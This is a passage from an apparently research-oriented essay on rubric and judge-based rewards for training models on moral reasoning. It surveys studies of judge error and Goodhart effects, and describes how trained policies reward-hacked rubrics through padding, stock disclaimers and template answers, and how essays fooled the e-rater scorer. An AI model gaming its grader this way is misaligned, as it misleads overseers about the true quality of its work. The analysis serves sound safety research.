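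Rao and Callison-Burch's tests give some idea of how large such errors are. On college chemistry exams graded against 27 yes-or-no criteria, the model Gemini-3-Flash agreed with human graders on 78 percent of 819 verdicts, and on about 81 percent after seeing five graded examples. In a second test, two judges graded research reports by AI systems. They disagreed on 14 to 15 percent of the criteria about enumeration or depth, but on 28 percent of those about critical analysis. Criteria such as "weighs the two claims and gives a reason" resemble the critical analysis criteria, so verdicts on moral arguments may be noisier than the chemistry figures suggest.

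The second test also shows that a grader can be more lenient toward some systems than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini-3-Flash's average scores for the three research systems were higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.15, 0.12 and 0.04.

In a third test, on 100 chatbot conversations, the judge identified 70 percent of the responses that were too brief but only 14 percent of those that were too long. If this held for moral arguments, most padded answers would pass the criterion "does not pad", and accurate verdicts on the other criteria would not correct the mistake. The evidence is limited because a language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, and a second round of annotation covered only half of them.

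### Qualities that no criterion covers

Averaging reduces errors in the verdicts but cannot add information that the criteria leave out. Suppose a checklist captures 70 percent of the variance in quality, and the other 30 percent comes from something unrelated to its items, perhaps how well the parts of the argument fit together. Even with perfect verdicts, the score's correlation with quality could not exceed √0.7, or about 0.84. The highest-scoring of 16 answers would have an expected quality of 1.48 instead of 1.77, because selecting by score would leave the missing qualities at their average level. (Under stronger optimization they may fall below it.) Adding criteria that divide the same 70 percent more finely would not help.

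When both limits apply, the checklist can lose its advantage. With 20 criteria, v = 1, r = 0.3 and 70 percent coverage, the expected quality is 1.22, slightly below the 1.25 from a holistic grade that has the same error variance but responds to everything that makes an argument good. If the holistic judge also missed the remaining 30 percent, its result would be 0.95. Which method does better therefore depends on whether the holistic judge responds to what the list omits. Sadler argues that lists are always incomplete, but his examples involve experienced academics, so they do not show whether a language model would respond to what a list leaves out.

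### When large errors are common

So far, more selection has helped, or at least not hurt. This depends on very large errors being very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error falls more slowly with its size than any exponential function does, so extreme errors are much more common.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about accepting only answers that score above a threshold, as that threshold keeps rising. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of accepted answers returns to its level without selection, because extremely high scores nearly always come from extreme error. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

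El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how average quality changes as selection on the score gets stricter, when quality lies between 0 and 1. With exponential error, average quality rises and then levels off. With power-law error, which has a heavier tail, it rises and then falls back to what it would be without selection. In their example, this happens even though the correlation between score and quality is above 0.9999 before selection.

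The fall occurs because a poor answer needs a larger error than a good one to pass the same high threshold. If errors follow a power law, answers that need a larger error to pass also exceed the threshold by more on average, so the poorer answers that pass tend to have higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting less than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9, and less than the top 14 percent when it is 0.99. By the same formula, choosing the best of 16 would require a correlation of about 0.998 to avoid this risk.

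A checklist score between 0 and 1 limits the size of the error, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result. A milder version of the problem can still occur. If one answer in 1,000 deserves full marks and gets them, while ten in 1,000 get full marks by mistake, about ten in every eleven answers with full marks don't deserve them. Drawing more candidates would not improve that ratio. A cap also means that an answer better than full marks require gets no extra credit.

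It isn't clear that heavy tails explain much of the observed reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for text that would earn extreme scores found none. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen quality decline when they optimized against learned graders of this kind. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because error and quality were not independent, although they acknowledge that a better search might find heavier tails.

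They illustrate this with a judge whose errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. The judge scores very good and very bad arguments perfectly, but its errors on middling ones, those within one standard deviation of the average, have a standard deviation of 2. A score of 3 is therefore about ten times as likely to come from a middling argument as from one whose quality is 3. As the threshold for acceptance rises, nearly all the accepted arguments are middling. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected quality of accepted arguments returns to the average. The calculation actually gives the top of the middling range, but either way, quality stops improving while the score keeps rising.

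El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heavier for worse answers. Expected quality then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Knowing which moral arguments receive a grader's largest errors is therefore more informative than knowing its average accuracy.

### Adding more judges

Asking the same model repeatedly seems to do little to correct a judge's correlated errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined three or five verdicts from the same model, exact agreement with the reference labels rose by at most 1.1 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4-nano. They also tried adding different judges, but a panel of three models did worse than the best of them alone, with 57.1 percent agreement against 60.4 percent. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each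 configuration only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

A weaker judge can cancel the benefit of averaging. If two judges make independent errors, their average is more accurate than the better judge only when the weaker judge's error variance is less than three times the better judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of judges as the source of the reward in training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions, with each judge reading the whole rubric and returning one rating. They then tested the model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with their own rubrics. It scored 0.338 when trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and 0.296 with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Training on the average of the two judges' ratings gave 0.307,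 well below the score with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

Discarding answers on which the judges disagreed worked better. When the two ratings for an answer differed by more than a set amount, the system replaced the answer's reward with the group mean, giving it zero advantage and so no direct effect on the update. This removed about 5 percent of the answers and raised the result to 0.347. A second pair of judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.364 with the same filter and a method that gave more weight to the more certain rating. The better of these two judges had reached 0.339 alone.

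These gains depended on the cutoff. On a subset of 1,000 questions, averaging scored 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 after filtering out 2 percent of the answers, 0.330 after 5 percent, and 0.251 after 14 percent. Some of this variation may be chance, since there is no obvious reason for a light filter to do worse than both no filter and a moderate one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

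The filter can't remove errors that both judges share, because these errors produce no disagreement. If both are lenient about criterion 4, Answer B keeps its high score. If only one is lenient, the disagreement might be the only sign that B lacks reasoning, but the filter would discard B instead of penalizing it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may discard an answer in which only one judge correctly noticed a problem.

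### Do simple sums beat overall judgment?

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies in which people used their overall judgment to predict an outcome from several pieces of information. He compared their predictions with scores from a formula that put the same information on a common scale and added it up with equal weights. The table shows how well each set correlated with the actual outcome.

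| What they predicted | Average human judge | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades, with Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades, with Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 |

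Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding relevant information but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, but the coded features did predict survival when a statistical model combined them. If language models share this weakness, the finding supports additive scoring over whole-list scoring, in which the judge does the combining.

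Dawes also found that the exact weights usually matter little. Even if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. But the weights can matter more when one quality tends to come at the expense of another. For the two answers about the promise, tripling the weight of criterion 4 reversed the order under a strict judge.

The formula works well when a higher value on each item predicts a better outcome, whatever the values of the other items. Dawes does not consider what happens when the people being judged adapt to the formula. Best-of-n with a few candidates is fairly close to the situations he studied, because the policy wrote its answers without adjusting to the checklist. Reinforcement learning is more like an admissions process in which every applicant has practiced against the formula thousands of times, so an item stops predicting quality if the policy can satisfy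 it without arguing better.

The policy can adapt to a holistic judge too, so Dawes's results do not show which format would lose more of its accuracy. They do suggest that the items easiest to imitate would be most vulnerable. Dawes defends using college grades in admissions partly because a grade average reflects three and a half years of work, which an applicant can't easily imitate. By contrast, a policy can satisfy the promise rubric's criterion about uncertainty by adding one sentence.

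## Extremal effects: when the best-scoring arguments are unlike ordinary ones

Averaging over criteria cancels some of a judge's random mistakes. It doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong thing once answers become unusual, and this can happen even with a judge that never makes a mistake.

Suppose a rubric has 20 presence criteria of equal weight. An answer that meets k of them scores k/20, while its quality is

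quality = k − 0.05k².

The first term gives credit for everything the answer includes. The second subtracts points for dilution, since each addition takes space and attention away from the rest. For moral arguments, the second term can also be read as a penalty for not weighing considerations against each other. A list of k considerations contains roughly k²/2 pairs, so the penalty is about a tenth of a point for each pair left unweighed.

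| Criteria met | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.55 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 4.80 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the policy's ordinary answers meet between 3 and 8 criteria, a higher score among them always means a better answer. If each number is equally common, the correlation between score and quality is 0.99, so a developer who checked the rubric against expert ratings of these answers would find almost nothing wrong with it. But beyond ten criteria, meeting each additional one lowers quality, and an answer that meets them all is no better than one that meets none.

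A 500-word answer about the promise to the dying friend has 100 words for each consideration if it covers five, but only 25 if it covers 20. These might include the friend's trust, the patients, the family, the law on bequests and the hospital's other donors. Every sentence may be true and relevant. But 20 considerations form 190 pairs, and the answer has no room to weigh even the few that matter, so it never explains why the promise should or shouldn't be kept. Even a strict judge would give this answer full marks if the criteria only require it to raise each consideration, whereas Answer B, the polished survey of topics, needed a lenient judge.

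The damage depends on how far the optimization goes. Suppose an ordinary answer meets each of 20 criteria independently with a probability of 0.275, or 5.5 criteria on average. The best of 16 answers will meet about 9, close to the ideal number, and the best of a thousand about 12. Reinforcement learning can raise the number to 20, because it changes the policy that produces the answers.

An absence criterion such as "does not pad" would change little if it had the same weight as the others. Suppose it replaces one of the 20 criteria. A focused answer that meets ten of the remaining 19 and does not pad scores 11/20, while an answer that includes everything and fails the padding criterion scores 19/20. The two would tie if the padding criterion had the weight of nine ordinary ones. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses a stronger correction, a factor that can halve the reward of an irrelevant,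 incoherent or padded answer. In the dilution model, even halving the reward would only lower the 20-item answer to 0.5, the same score as the ten-item answer.

The formula is an assumption, and real arguments may reach their best quality earlier or later than halfway down a list. A short rubric might never reach that point. Most of the evidence on whether long rubrics reach it comes from medicine.

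### Better by the rubric, worse overall

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. In their main comparison, the training judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92 percent of individual verdicts.

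The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts without ties, the panel favored the trained model with the rubrics and the original without them. Mistakes by the training judge can't explain this disagreement, because the same three stronger models produced both sets of verdicts.

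The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges rated the five narrower dimensions before giving an overall score, so they were not quite holistic graders. They were also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This probably strengthened their preference for the original model. The factual correctness scale also counted errors, so an answer could lose points just by making more claims. That seems to be roughly what happened. When the trained model satisfied more presence criteria on a prompt, its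 answers tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' composition explains the result. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria had 90.2 percent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 percent. During training, satisfaction of presence criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while satisfaction of absence criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Satisfaction rose most for criteria that called for a safety disclaimer, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

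Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this mechanism is correlational. They did not run the direct test, which would be to train a second model on rubrics with more weight on absence criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. The 90.2 percent figure also includes style criteria, such as using clear language without jargon, that an answer doesn't satisfy by adding content. Without those criteria, the share is about 79 percent.

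A second comparison used prompts from HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 percent of their weight to absence criteria. The trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 on these prompts. The smaller decline fits the idea of dilution, since the answers became 1.7 times as long instead of 2.8 times. It doesn't show that more balanced rubrics protect a model, because the model had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them.

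Rubrics for moral reasoning may have a similar imbalance, since presence criteria also have about nine-tenths of the weight in *MoReBench*. But adding more may harm a moral argument differently than a medical answer, where an extra claim can be false and a reader can look it up. An extra consideration in a moral argument is usually true, and the harm comes from the argument no longer having room to work through it.

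### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked quality throughout training, not only at the end. In the main run, Qwen3-8B trained on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered 1,000 prompts from the hard portion of HealthBench, none of them used in training. Both the training judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The reference judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge, so developers rarely train against such a model directly.

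Both scores rose at first. Near step 240, the reference score peaked at 31.2 percent and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On a separate set of science questions, the reference score fell from a peak of 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600. The late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on the science questions all of them reached the length limit.

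Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce this pattern. If the reference judge always scored ten points too low, its curve would be ten points lower at every step but would still rise, peak and fall in the same places.

The argument rules out only constant errors. If the reference judge marks down template-like answers more than they deserve, its error grows as the policy writes more of them, and the reference curve bends downward even if quality doesn't fall. Yang and colleagues concede that their test cannot exclude this, and they point to the templates themselves as further evidence of a real decline. That evidence is fairly convincing for placeholder lists. It would be less convincing for moral arguments, because a reference judge might mark down answers just for surveying many considerations, and some philosophers would disagree with that penalty.

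The reference score can show that a stronger judge found fewer criteria satisfied, largely because the training judge passed criteria that the answers did not meet. But because it is also a rubric score, it cannot show that an answer meeting every criterion was bad. The comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues is more informative on that question.

The paper is named after its remedy, which scores answers on a changing part of the rubric. At each training step, the system removes a random fraction of the criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward at steps where that criterion is missing.

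With about half of the criteria removed, the average reference score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on the medical prompts and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on the science questions. The peaks were only slightly higher than with no criteria removed, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Two smaller models gained between 0 and 5.3 points, and the better fraction to remove varied. Removing 60 percent of the medical criteria did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Nearly all of these results come from single runs.

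Yang and colleagues also tested the reverse method, which gives extra weight to whichever criteria currently separate the answers in a group. It scored 27.0 percent on average, lower than the unmodified rubric. They suggest that it concentrated the pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

Dropout is less effective when several criteria reward the same thing. If three items in a moral rubric all reward admitting uncertainty, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping whole groups, which raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

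None of this would cure dilution. In the model with 20 criteria, removing a random half means that each item earns credit at half as many steps, but an answer that covers all 20 still gets full marks on every subset. If anything, making it unpredictable which criteria will count strengthens the incentive to include everything. Yang and colleagues show mathematically that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, random removal rescales every answer's expected advantage by the same factor. It also adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. This would discourage a stock disclaimer that satisfies one item more than it would discourage a survey that satisfies them all.

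### What a single score pushes to extremes

Overall grades have the same weakness, and researchers measured it there first. Gao and colleagues studied reward models that take an answer and return a single number, with no list of criteria. Because human ratings are expensive, they treated the scores of one large reward model as the "true" scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the large one to track the "true" score.

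The true score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. With that model's average score set to zero, two formulas fit the curves well:

- Best-of-n sampling: true score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain and β the decline, and both depend on the grader and the method. The first formula has the same form as the dilution model, in which α is 1, β is 0.05 and the number of criteria replaces distance. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks halfway to the distance at which all the improvement has disappeared, and under reinforcement learning it peaks about 37 percent of the way there.

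Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. Independent, normally distributed errors would not have made the true score fall, so the most plausible cause is that the graders were scoring answers unlike any they were trained on. This is an inference from the shape of the curves, since no experiment isolated the cause.

The decline was smaller with larger graders, and graders with more training data also did better. But a larger policy did not exploit the grader more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same distance from their starting points.

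The formula also implies that retraining the grader with fresh labels would help. If developers do this several times during training, using the policy's current answers each time, the predicted gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Retraining reduces the loss described by β without changing α, so it would help with extremal errors but not regressional ones. The prediction assumes that both coefficients stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

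Later work suggests it can be hard to teach such a grader about unusually good answers in advance. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added 5,000 answers from other models to a reward model's training data, but this made it no better at guiding the policy. They suspect that a reward model learns the superficial habits of the models that wrote the examples. Others have succeeded with as many as 20 million examples, far more than anyone has for moral arguments.

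A holistic judge today is usually a large language model that follows written instructions, so its peak may come much later than those of the small reward models from 2022. The medical comparison doesn't settle this, because its rubric-free judges only read finished answers, and no policy trained on their grades. They preferred the original model, which shows that rubric training made the answers worse by their standards, but doesn't show that training on those standards would have gone better.

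Such training would push to extremes whatever features improve the judge's overall impression, which for moral arguments probably include polish, confidence and apparent depth. Suppose the judge gives higher marks to answers that draw distinctions. This is reasonable for ordinary answers, since an argument about the promise improves if it separates what the friend wanted from what he had a right to demand. But a policy under strong optimization pressure might distinguish five senses of "obligation" and three of "harm", each in a confident, polished paragraph, until readers can't tell which distinction the verdict depends on. The judge may still give the answer a high mark, because it has seldom encountered a shallow text with so many features of a deep one.

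A holistic judge has one advantage here. It can withhold credit for the twentieth consideration, and it can lower the grade if it notices that an argument has become crowded. In the dilution model, a judge that perceived quality correctly would stop rewarding additions after the tenth, while the additive rubric would keep rewarding them however capable the judge was.

But if the judge fails to notice, the developer has little evidence of the problem. With a rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues could see that disclaimers had become far more common while answers were no better at avoiding the listed errors. A single score would only have shown that the answers were getting better. Someone would have to suspect that a policy had learned to sound deep, devise a measure of apparent depth, and apply it to answers from before and after training. Length is easy to measure, but confidence is harder, and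 apparent depth is difficult even to define separately from depth.

The rubric's record is also limited to the listed items. In the medical experiment, the largest change was that responses became less concise, which was detected because judges without the rubric rated conciseness.

### Errors among the best answers

If the trouble lies with unusually high-scoring answers, a developer could try to make the rubric more accurate for them in particular. Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for doing this. They assume that the quality of the original policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the score has the same spread but may put the answers in the wrong order. The usual training objective, which balances reward against distance from the original policy, multiplies the probability of an answer with score s by a factor proportional to

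e^(s/τ),

where a smaller τ means stronger optimization. With τ = 0.1, this factor is about 148 times as large for an answer that scores 1 as for one that scores 0.5. Errors in ranking poor answers therefore matter little, since the trained policy rarely writes them.

Suppose the score ranks the worse half of the answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half. The highest score then goes to a middling answer. As optimization strengthens, expected quality approaches 0.5, its value before training. If the score instead reverses the worse half and ranks the better half correctly, expected quality approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ranking only the top 10 percent correctly is enough to nearly reach the best possible result at a moderate distance from the original policy.

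The theory assumes that answers of equal quality get equal scores. The dilution model violates this assumption, because answers that meet 8 and 12 criteria are equally good but score 0.40 and 0.60. Still, testing the grader on average answers seems to be a poor way to predict how it will behave in training.

Ordinary rubrics often give excellent and very good answers the same score because both satisfy the same items. To break such ties, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from stronger models, scored them with the current rubric and took the two highest. The language model GPT-4.1 then identified what distinguished the two and wrote the difference into the rubric. They could then repeat the process with the revised rubric. For one medical prompt, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

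They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with these rubrics, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. On health questions, the win rate was 21.7 percent with the initial rubrics. It was 22.4 percent when the rubrics were refined with one pair of answers from a fairly good model, 26.5 percent with one pair from an excellent model, and 34.4 percent with four pairs from a varied set of excellent models. In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2 percent with the initial rubrics to 49.6 percent with the most refined ones.

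During longer training, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then rapidly got worse. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer but eventually declined too.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues did this so that a mismatch between the rubric writer's preferences and the judge's could not affect the results. But it means the win rates partly measure how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

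The refined rubrics were still poor at telling good answers apart. On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3 percent of the time, and the most refined rubrics matched it 47.9 percent of the time. Ties counted as mistakes, so these figures shouldn't be compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Rubrics refined with four pairs from a single excellent model reached 49.2 percent but produced a slightly weaker policy, so accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain how well the policy performs.

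These experiments compare better rubrics with worse ones, so they don't show how a capable holistic judge would have done. They support the more limited claim that if someone can name what makes one answer better than another, a developer can add it to a rubric in one sentence, whereas a reward model may need many examples to learn it.

In the promise example, the procedure might start from two strong arguments that both weigh the friend's claim against the patients'. If only one explains what would change its conclusion, as Answer A did, a new criterion could reward that. Doctors can confirm that a diagnosis requires a scan, but the claim that a good moral argument must state what would reverse its conclusion rests on the judgment of whoever compares the two answers. If each round of refinement adds another criterion, the rubric may distinguish among today's best arguments but also give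 the policy a longer list of things to include.

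## Causal effects: producing the marks of good argument without the reasoning

Rubric writers usually start from features they have seen in good arguments. Whether rewarding such a feature improves arguments depends on why good arguments have it.

A feature can correlate with quality because quality produces it. Good arguments tend to be longer, for example, because working through a difficult case takes more words. A common cause may also produce both, since a writer who thinks carefully will reason better and notice more objections. Sometimes the feature itself makes the argument better, as when answering an objection removes a reader's reason for rejecting the conclusion. Expert ratings could show the same correlation in all three cases, but adding the feature improves the argument only in the third.

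Suppose half of 100 arguments about the promise to the dying friend are good. Eighty percent of the good ones address an objection, as do 30 percent of the weak ones.

| | Addresses an objection | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Weak | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Suppose that 50 of 100 arguments are good, and that 55 address an objection, of which 40 are good. An argument that addresses an objection then has a 73 percent chance of being good, compared with 50 percent for an argument picked at random. If training adds a token objection to each of the other 45 arguments and changes nothing else, the share that pass a simple check for an objection rises from 55 to 100 percent, but the share that are good stays at 50 percent. The check no longer helps distinguish good arguments from weak ones, because they all pass it.

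If best-of-n sampling selected arguments that raise an objection, 73 percent of the selected arguments would be good, and the 15 weak arguments that pass are an ordinary regressional error. Under reinforcement learning, 73 percent of the rewarded arguments are also good at first, so training may strengthen careful thought along with the habit of mentioning objections. But the habit is probably easier to learn, and a token objection gets the same reward as a serious one.

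Adding an objection can improve an argument. A person writing out the strongest objection sometimes discovers that the conclusion is wrong, and a language model might benefit similarly, since each sentence it writes depends on the ones before. If writing an objection turned a fifth of the 35 weak arguments that lacked one into good arguments, the share of good arguments would rise to 57 percent. However, a criterion that only requires mentioning an objection gives no extra credit for this improvement.

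### Marks and constituents

Many rubric criteria describe marks of good reasoning, which are features that tend to accompany it. Others describe constituents, which are part of the reasoning itself. A developer can often rewrite a criterion about a mark so that it asks for a constituent:

| Mark | Constituent |
|---|---|
| Names a moral theory | A principle from the theory supports the verdict, and the argument would fail without it |
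| Mentions an objection | The objection would defeat the claim if it were sound, and the argument answers it |
| Admits uncertainty | The argument identifies a doubtful premise and explains how the verdict depends on it |

Answer B, the polished survey of topics, mentions the objection that the dead cannot be harmed but doesn't reply to it. The objection is serious because, if breaking the promise harms nobody, it is less clear why the promise should outweigh the patients' interests. To meet the stricter criterion, B would need to reply, perhaps by arguing that breaking the promise betrays the friend's trust whether or not it harms him.

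Even the stricter wording doesn't guarantee a good argument. A policy could learn to write something that has the form of a reply, so the judge would still have to decide whether the reply succeeds. An argument might also answer one serious objection and fail because of another. To rule out both problems, a criterion would have to require that the conclusion withstand every serious objection, which is close to asking the judge for a holistic grade of the argument.

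Even less ambitious criteria about constituents are probably harder to check than criteria about marks, just as Rao and Callison-Burch's judges disagreed more often about critical analysis than about enumeration. Suppose that, after training, 40 of the 50 good arguments contain a serious objection with a reply, and the other 60 arguments contain only a token objection. A judge that checks only for a mention of an objection passes all 100, so half of the passing arguments are good. A second judge requires a serious objection with a reply, and correctly passes 90 percent of the arguments that have one. If it also wrongly passes 20 percent of those with token objections, 79 percent of the passing arguments are good. If it wrongly passes 70 percent of them, the figure is 55 percent, only slightly better than with the first judge.

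### Does a moral reasoning test measure reasoning?

A developer could avoid marks by asking models to reconstruct arguments whose structure is already known. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tried this with arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Depending on the question, the model had to supply the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. A language model compared the answers with reference arguments, which another model had extracted from the articles and a person had reviewed.

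The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's claims that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference claims that the model found). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1.

Kierans and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and found several causes of these low scores that had little to do with bad reasoning. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the reference had only one. A model that lists four, including the correct one, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. Listing only the correct conclusion would have scored 1. In another case, the reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. Models frequently split this into one claim about deception and another about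 promises. The judge matched neither claim to the full conclusion, so the answer scored 0.

Further experiments with newer models supported this explanation. Telling the model how many premises to supply raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.52 to 0.68. A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most models. With the best instructions for each model, all five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Choosing the best result afterwards inflates these scores somewhat.

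Format doesn't fully explain the scores. When all five models received the same improved instructions, their average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 led the others by about 0.09. The higher scores also may not measure reasoning. Removing the source passage from questions about conclusions barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, and Kierans and colleagues think the models had already learned these well-known arguments. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), and nobody has measured how well human experts would do.

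The test works like a checklist because it gives credit for matching listed claims. If a developer used the test score as a training reward, a policy could probably raise its score a good deal by learning how many claims to list, without getting better at working out what follows from what.

### Marks in an overall grade

A holistic grader can respond to the marks of good argument even without a list of them. Automated essay scoring is a clear example, because developers built the programs to reproduce human readers' overall grades.

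Ellis Page, who developed the first such system in the 1960s, called the quality he wanted to measure a "trin" and the measurable stand-in for it a "prox". A program could not judge whether a student chose words well, but it could count how many of the student's words were not on a list of common words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) argues that the field never really moved beyond this idea. He compares these proxies to the books in a house. Someone with full bookshelves on three walls is probably well read, but people can buy books by the foot to look well read.

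E-rater, a program from Educational Testing Service (ETS), gave each essay on the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, a single score from 1 to 6. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014), a compendium of ETS research, describes a study with about 1,700 prospective students. E-rater's score was within one point of a human reader's for 93 percent of the essays. Two human readers were within one point of each other for 99 percent.

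*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), summarized in the compendium, then tested the program on essays written to mislead it. Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and assessment specialists, wrote 63 essays after reading a description of how e-rater worked. Human readers' scores were still within one point of each other 92 percent of the time, but e-rater's scores were within one point of theirs only about 65 percent of the time. E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays that the writers expected it to overrate. The most successful strategy was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Other strategies combined faulty logic or rambling with relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

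The writers also tried to make e-rater underrate an essay, but succeeded in only 10 of 24 cases. Adding the marks of good writing to a bad essay was apparently easier than writing a good essay without them. The writers were deliberately exploiting the program, so this is also an example of adversarial Goodhart. Their strategies for raising scores worked because e-rater gave credit for features they could add without writing well.

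Perelman and three undergraduates later automated the process with BABEL, a program that turned one to three keywords into pages of grammatical-looking nonsense. Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a practice website that used e-rater, and all scored at least 4. Sixteen got the top score of 6, including one with the words "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity." Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. According to Perelman, e-rater assessed development and organization by counting an essay's sections and measuring their average length.

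ETS responded by adding filters. Later versions of e-rater sent essays with repeated paragraphs to human readers, and Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) worked on detecting essays generated by BABEL. They acknowledged that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything." Perelman objected that students couldn't use BABEL in an exam anyway, but could still memorize long words and pad their essays. As a more general safeguard, ETS also based GRE essay scores entirely on human ratings and used e-rater only to decide when an essay needed another reader.

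A modern language model would presumably reject BABEL's nonsense, so these results don't show how easily it would overrate a moral argument. They do show that a grader can agree closely with human grades on ordinary essays without responding to the same qualities as the humans. A holistic judge might prefer long, fluent, well-organized arguments only because such arguments are usually better.

### What training does with a planted bias

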